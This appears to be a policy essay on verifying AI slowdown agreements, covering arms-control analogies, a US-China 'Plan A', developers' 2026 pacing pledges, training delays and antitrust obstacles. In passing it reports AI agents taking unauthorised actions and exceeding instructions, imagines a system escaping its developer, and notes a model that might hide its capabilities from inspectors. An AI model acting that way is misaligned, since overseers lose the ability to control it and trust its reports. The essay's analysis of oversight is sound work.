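
Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but inspection can also make a country less secure. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason states sign so few arms control agreements, even though arms races are expensive. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure a country is complying, but what they see may also help their own government attack that country or catch up with it. For many weapons, no level of inspection is both revealing enough and safe enough.

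At the start of Gan's example, the agreement leaves each country 0.64 better off than an open race would, after paying for monitoring. This margin falls to 0.30 after a year and 0.04 after 18 months. If the secrets inspectors learned were worth 0.30 to a country, it would leave after about a year instead of 18.9 months. Leaks would also shorten the response window, because the follower makes 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader.

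Katzke and Futerman also discuss work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control is easiest when inspectors can easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is not already integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman conclude that controlling AI in general would probably fail but that controlling superintelligence could succeed, because a project to build it would stand out and nobody would depend on the technology yet.

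In 2024, it was reasonable to expect that rivals could check for a slowdown by looking for huge training runs. That is less convincing now that companies use the same models and chips to serve customers and to speed up their own research. A huge training run is still easy to spot, but agents' work on the next model is hard to distinguish from customer use.

### How inspectors counted warheads

Under the START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons and the number of warheads they carried, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles. The host country could cover the warheads first, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

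Other agreements limited what inspectors could learn. The Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed surveillance flights over other members' territory. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the country being observed could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, with no more than the agreed resolution. It could also insist on supplying the aircraft. Earlier, in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists had worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

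For AI, the equivalent of a warhead cover would be a device that reports only whether a data centre has kept to the agreed limits. Both sides could help build it and take samples apart to look for hidden functions. Bucknall and colleagues think verification research is one of the areas of AI safety best suited to cooperation between rivals.

This approach works better for chips than for research. An inspector can count warheads without uncovering them, but usually has to look at an experiment to judge whether it would make AI more capable.

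AI Frontiers replies that whole-lab inspection would do companies little harm, because hackers, spies and departing employees can already take their secrets. Companies would probably lose more than this suggests, because an inspector with full access gets all the information immediately, while a thief takes some risk to get part of it, often late. Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings suggest that the company still has secrets worth protecting.

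### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. It calls the proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario the two governments reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

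The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move almost all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side could audit the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says the countries could trace about 98.5% of existing chips and would need one or two years to prepare the technology to monitor the whitesites.

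The plan deals with secrecy mainly through disclosure. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that data centres training frontier models would publish their model designs and training methods, while those serving customers would stay private. This would make hidden research on declared chips much harder and help safety researchers everywhere. The leading country would also have to hand over its technical advantage, which Coe and Vaynman would expect it to refuse to do. To agree, it would have to believe that an unrestrained race was worse.

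Published research would also help anyone running a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's equations give a similar answer if the project learns nothing from others and starts with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, which is what the follower's own research amounts to in the model. With no new chips, it would need about 20 years to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. If its computing power doubled every six months, it would need about four years. Monitoring chip factories may therefore matter more than finding every hidden chip.

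To deal with leaks, the AI Futures Project would limit new algorithms and let computing power grow instead, because a secret project could copy algorithms but not computing power. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses a criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder" because a country that abandoned the agreement could quickly use it to race. Gan's window shrinks for the same reason, and would not shrink if the agreement also limited the number of chips.

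Comparing Gan's 18.9 months with a five-year pause makes Plan A look weaker than it is, because Gan assumes that a cheater can secretly use all of its growing computing power. Under Plan A, a country could secretly use only its hidden chips. To use the rest, it would have to deceive the auditors or expel them, and the other side would know about an expulsion the same day. Plan A therefore depends most on whether the auditors could recognise forbidden research inside a whitesite, which is also the hardest thing for them to check.

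### Would China and the United States accept it?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's supply of technology to get a deal. Gan's model supports the first point. If the leader expects to win 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain from the agreement, and cooperation ends after 10.8 months. At 60%, it ends after 2.9 months.

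Astral Codex Ten argues the opposite, that China should welcome Plan A because China is behind and the plan would enforce a tie. That is plausible if the deal lets China catch up before the pause, as shared research would. China would find a deal that froze the present gap much less attractive.

The United States could also slow its own companies before any deal. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that this would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less advanced American models to learn from or steal. For the same reason, the follower in Gan's model takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that is only six months ahead. Slowing first would therefore give Washington a limited time to negotiate.

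Some preparation has begun. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its planned talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI-run research. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) brought together researchers from China and elsewhere to examine what the US and China could learn from earlier cooperation.

Those earlier agreements also show that inspectors can tell a government whether its rival is keeping an agreement but cannot make the rival want to keep it. Russia suspended New START, the last of the START treaties, in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

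## What did developers do in 2026 when they called for a slower pace?

Inspectors can bring about a slowdown only between developers that would hold back if they trusted each other. In 2026 the heads of the four largest American developers all endorsed a slower pace. What they did that year does not clearly show whether they meant it, because none of them could confirm that all the others had slowed down. But their policies, promises and handling of training runs give some evidence of how they would behave if they could confirm it.

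### What their policies say about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. The company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

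Rivals can therefore lead OpenAI to lower its standards by being careless, but not to raise them by being careful. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind similarly said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model without guaranteed safeguards. Semafor reports that a board member compared the promise to tying the company to the mast. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

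The new policy requires Anthropic to delay only while it is ahead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. With a two-month lead, it would wait two months at most. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model does much the same when the danger is high: it gives up its lead but stays in the race. If every developer adopted this rule, only the leader would have to wait.

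None of these clauses obliges a company to slow down because its rivals have. Anthropic comes closest in the essay *When AI builds itself*, where it states that it expects it would slow down in that case, but this is not a policy rule.

### What they asked for and promised

In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development, because no adequate ones existed yet. These tools would include technical methods and rules for companies and countries. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some of them run the research that such tools would slow, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

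John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. That is a sensible use for a non-binding statement, because in Baliga and Sjöström's model, a race caused by doubt cannot start if it is common knowledge that one side is reluctant. But the signatories' personal reluctance is only indirect evidence of what their companies would do.

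On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next morning. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from models too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything. He believed that researchers could learn a lot from the models of 2026, and that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

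Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

His rivals answered within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to Berkowitz. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators. This was the only specific commitment in the three replies, and it was to inspection rather than a slower pace.

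The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed on 29 September. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

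On 3 December the White House added deadlines. The companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls were to follow by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A company could meet all of these deadlines without slowing down. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who two weeks earlier had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

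### A speed limit or a ceiling?

In October, Altman took his employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how difficult pacing is, and how much harder it is to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

By 30 November, when both companies published essays on the subject, their emphases differed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit, and pacing of the frontier itself. Under the speed limit, a company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The government could also block releases, and even internal training, if the risk to the public was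 unacceptable.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. This should be easier to check than most pacing promises. An embedded evaluator would need to know when the company finished training a model and what it used the model for over the next two weeks, but would not have to measure how fast research was going. But the rule covers only models that "advance the frontier", so someone has to decide which models do.

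OpenAI proposed a ceiling on AI intelligence. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman's call for limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. To enforce the ceiling, inspectors would have to agree on how to measure the intelligence of a system that might be hiding some of it. A ceiling above today's models would also leave developers free to race towards it. The two proposals could work together, but a company could keep to one without keeping to the other.

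### What slowed down

Talk of pacing coincided with some actual delays. OpenAI announced the first in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then became the second leading developer to reveal a pause in training. Beaumont (2026) describes two further delays at OpenAI in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Amodei disclosed the last of the delays in his November essay.

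| Disclosed | What the company held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might be critically good at hacking |
| About 1 September | Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions |
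| Late September | OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Agents had exceeded their instructions, and the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | Time to improve its security and the model's alignment |

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security targets before going back. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies were slowing some of their work but neither was stopping.

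The delays disclosed in August and September followed failures in the companies' own systems, so the companies may have just been making repairs. The November delay is better evidence of restraint. Amodei says no incident prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to better protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival gained all six weeks, a three-month lead would shrink by half.

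The real sacrifice is probably smaller. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and Anthropic's other research continues while it waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what each measure would achieve:

| Measure | Estimated effect (median) |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
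| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day waiting period | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The waiting periods have more effect because they recur with every new model, and the estimates assume that companies observe them throughout the coming acceleration. Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low and stresses that the estimates for the longer waiting period are very uncertain. Even so, a delay that sets Anthropic back by days rather than weeks is a much weaker signal than it looks, because a careless developer could copy it without losing much progress.

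OpenAI's new monitoring was less dramatic than a two-week pause but may have slowed its work more. The company estimated that the monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, that would reduce the monitored work by about a sixth for as long as the monitoring continued, while a two-week pause takes up only 4% of a year.

Outsiders could confirm very little of this. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that some people online asked what evidence they could see that OpenAI had fixed its problems. Others suspected that safety pauses might become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and 刘 agrees that outsiders would find it hard to tell a real safety pause from a failed run.

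Readers raised the same doubt about Anthropic's delay in comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). One suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. METR's six embedded employees could presumably find out whether pretraining had begun. But the delay is a concession only if Anthropic would otherwise have started in November, which would be harder for them to establish.

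### What carried on

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before in the same autumn that Amodei called for slower progress. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, weeks after announcing its first pause. GPT-6.1 was late, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was also released in November.

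The Next Web reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model, called for a coordinated slowdown, and then released the model anyway and filed for a stock market listing.

These releases do not break any promise, because pacing allows companies to keep training and selling models. But nobody has said what rate of progress would be too fast, so it is hard to imagine a release that would break such a promise.

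Developers' spending suggests that they will speed up later. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's securities filing showed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors on the day its president was due at the White House for the signing of the accord. Some of the new chips will serve customers, and a company that expected a slowdown might still buy them. But a company with bills this large needs revenue from better models to pay them, so each new contract makes a long slowdown more expensive.

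### Which game does this look like?

A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would call for a slower pace too, because it prefers mutual restraint to a race. But it would keep racing even if it had evidence that its rivals had stopped, unless somebody punished developers that raced.

Martin says the companies seem to see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough, they are in an assurance game instead. Anthropic's offer to slow down if others verifiably do, and its decision to let evaluators in first, also fit an assurance game. Its proposal for legal speed limits fits a prisoner's dilemma better, though a company unsure of its rivals' motives might want a law in either game.

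Two of StanislavKrym's readers explained Anthropic's conduct in ways that imply different games. One suggested that Amodei might see a 20% chance of catastrophe if Anthropic hurries and a 40% chance if somebody else does. If a rival is already racing, joining in with even odds of winning lowers the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 30%. If the rival has stopped, racing raises it from zero to 20%. A company that cared only about avoiding catastrophe should therefore hold back if it was at least one-third sure that its rival would too. Including the earlier payoffs for winning and losing raises that threshold to 62%. This is an assurance game, so checkable evidence could end the race.

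The other reader guessed that Amodei puts the risk of catastrophe below 1% if Anthropic gets there first under his leadership. Suppose the risk is 1% in that case and still 40% if a rival gets there first. A company that cared only about catastrophe would then need to be 95% sure that its rival would slow down too before slowing down itself. With the earlier payoffs included, no amount of trust would be enough. Such a company would also ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone, so Anthropic's actions so far don't show which reader is right. A rival would learn more from Anthropic's honest estimate of its own risk than from another essay in favour of pacing.

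Neither simple game explains why a company would delay its next model while its rivals carried on. Fudenberg and Koh's model does, because a leading company's advantage lets it wait at a dangerous point. Anthropic was slightly ahead in November, and its policy is to use its lead in this way. Matching delays from OpenAI, Google and Musk's company would be stronger evidence of an assurance game, but there is no public sign of them yet.

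Some of the year's restraint also suited the companies' interests. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so it had less to lose from training fewer models. When Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, he said the company had too much safety work to do, but it had also just reported weak results to investors. Its revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was more than $11.5 billion.

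Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei is probably sincere but that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing, which went ahead in November. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would force rivals to adopt tests and audits that it already carries out. Karpf would prefer regulators who don't take their rules from the industry, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already be much more aggressive.

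Karpf is right that the proposals would burden Anthropic less than its rivals, but Amodei's November essay is hard to explain as simply an attempt to protect the company. An established company seeking protection would usually want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argued against both. He wants states to be free to go further than Congress in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the safety rules.

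Karpf also objects that bank supervision works only because the law requires banks to admit supervisors. Amodei's proposed law would resolve this objection, if Congress passes it, by requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators. It would not resolve Karpf's worry that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the companies they evaluate.

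### Why they cannot simply sign an agreement

Companies that agree to slow down together risk violating the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release no more than one frontier model every six months, their customers would wait longer for better products and could sue for three times their losses.

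Good intentions might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, reasoning that the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that exceptions are for Congress to make. A court might see a catastrophic risk from AI differently, but a company would have to sign before knowing whether it would.

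Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. They may both be right. A company can isolate its tests, admit evaluators or delay a model on its own, and competitors can lobby together for a law, but a joint promise to limit progress carries antitrust risk.

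The law therefore makes checkable evidence more useful. Developers in an assurance game don't strictly need a contract, because each can watch what the others do and decide for itself. Anthropic could lawfully announce a delay, and OpenAI could independently respond with its own. But if an evaluator working for both passed one company's training schedule to the other, a court might treat that as evidence of a secret agreement.

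Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on companies independently imitating each other. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This may help explain why safety practices spread between rivals that don't trust each other. Imitation is a less promising way to spread delays, because a company that delays loses customers as well as gaining recruits.

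A law or a regulator could solve both the antitrust problem and the prisoner's dilemma by imposing the same limit on every developer, but in September the White House wanted neither. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", that the US was ahead of China, and that he wanted to keep it that way.

### The reaction in China

The Chinese government took Amodei's proposal as an attack. In his September essay, he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it sought an agreement. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests, according to a TechRadar feature also called *Pacing the Frontier*. His reaction is understandable, because a slowdown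 combined with export controls would tend to keep China in second place.

Amodei had suggested starting with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, which he thought was the most feasible agreement. He expected it to be harder to agree on testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a limit on the speed at which AI improves itself. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would mean giving up little strategic advantage.

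The only concrete result so far is more modest than any of these. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The hotline is apparently part of the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September. It could spread proof of danger. If an American system escaped from its developer and Washington told Beijing at once, both governments could revise their estimates of the risk, and each would know that the other knew about the escape.

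But a hotline can't show either government how fast the other country is developing AI, and neither has to use it. A government that reports an accident also reveals what its systems can do and how badly it controls them. If Beijing never called, Washington could not tell whether Chinese developers had avoided serious incidents, had failed to notice them, or had kept them quiet.

### Pause first, or pace?

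Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the third.

Lifland wants the opposite order. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In his view, American companies should resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they can without losing.

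Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he hopes to gain a year or two. Lifland thinks reaching that point will take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the researchers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right about alignment, the United States could come close to finishing the safety work by using up that lead, and a deal with China would be a useful addition. The deal would be necessary for safety if Lifland is right, because the lead would cover only a fraction of the time needed.

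An American pause would also be a much stronger signal than anything the companies did in 2026, because a government that meant to win the race would not want to stop its own developers. But the United States would give up part of a short lead, and China might use the time to catch up. Lifland would limit that loss by resuming development if talks failed, so his plan depends on being able to tell within months whether China is negotiating seriously.

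Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's answer to the fear of China, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He objects to the strategy of leading by example. Amodei admits that his Race to the Top works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence to improve its rivals' standards, and its rivals race harder in response. Mowshowitz thinks the improved standards don't justify the faster race, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for what it is trying to build. He adds, and Amodei concedes, that a company can also set an example from second place, though with less influence.
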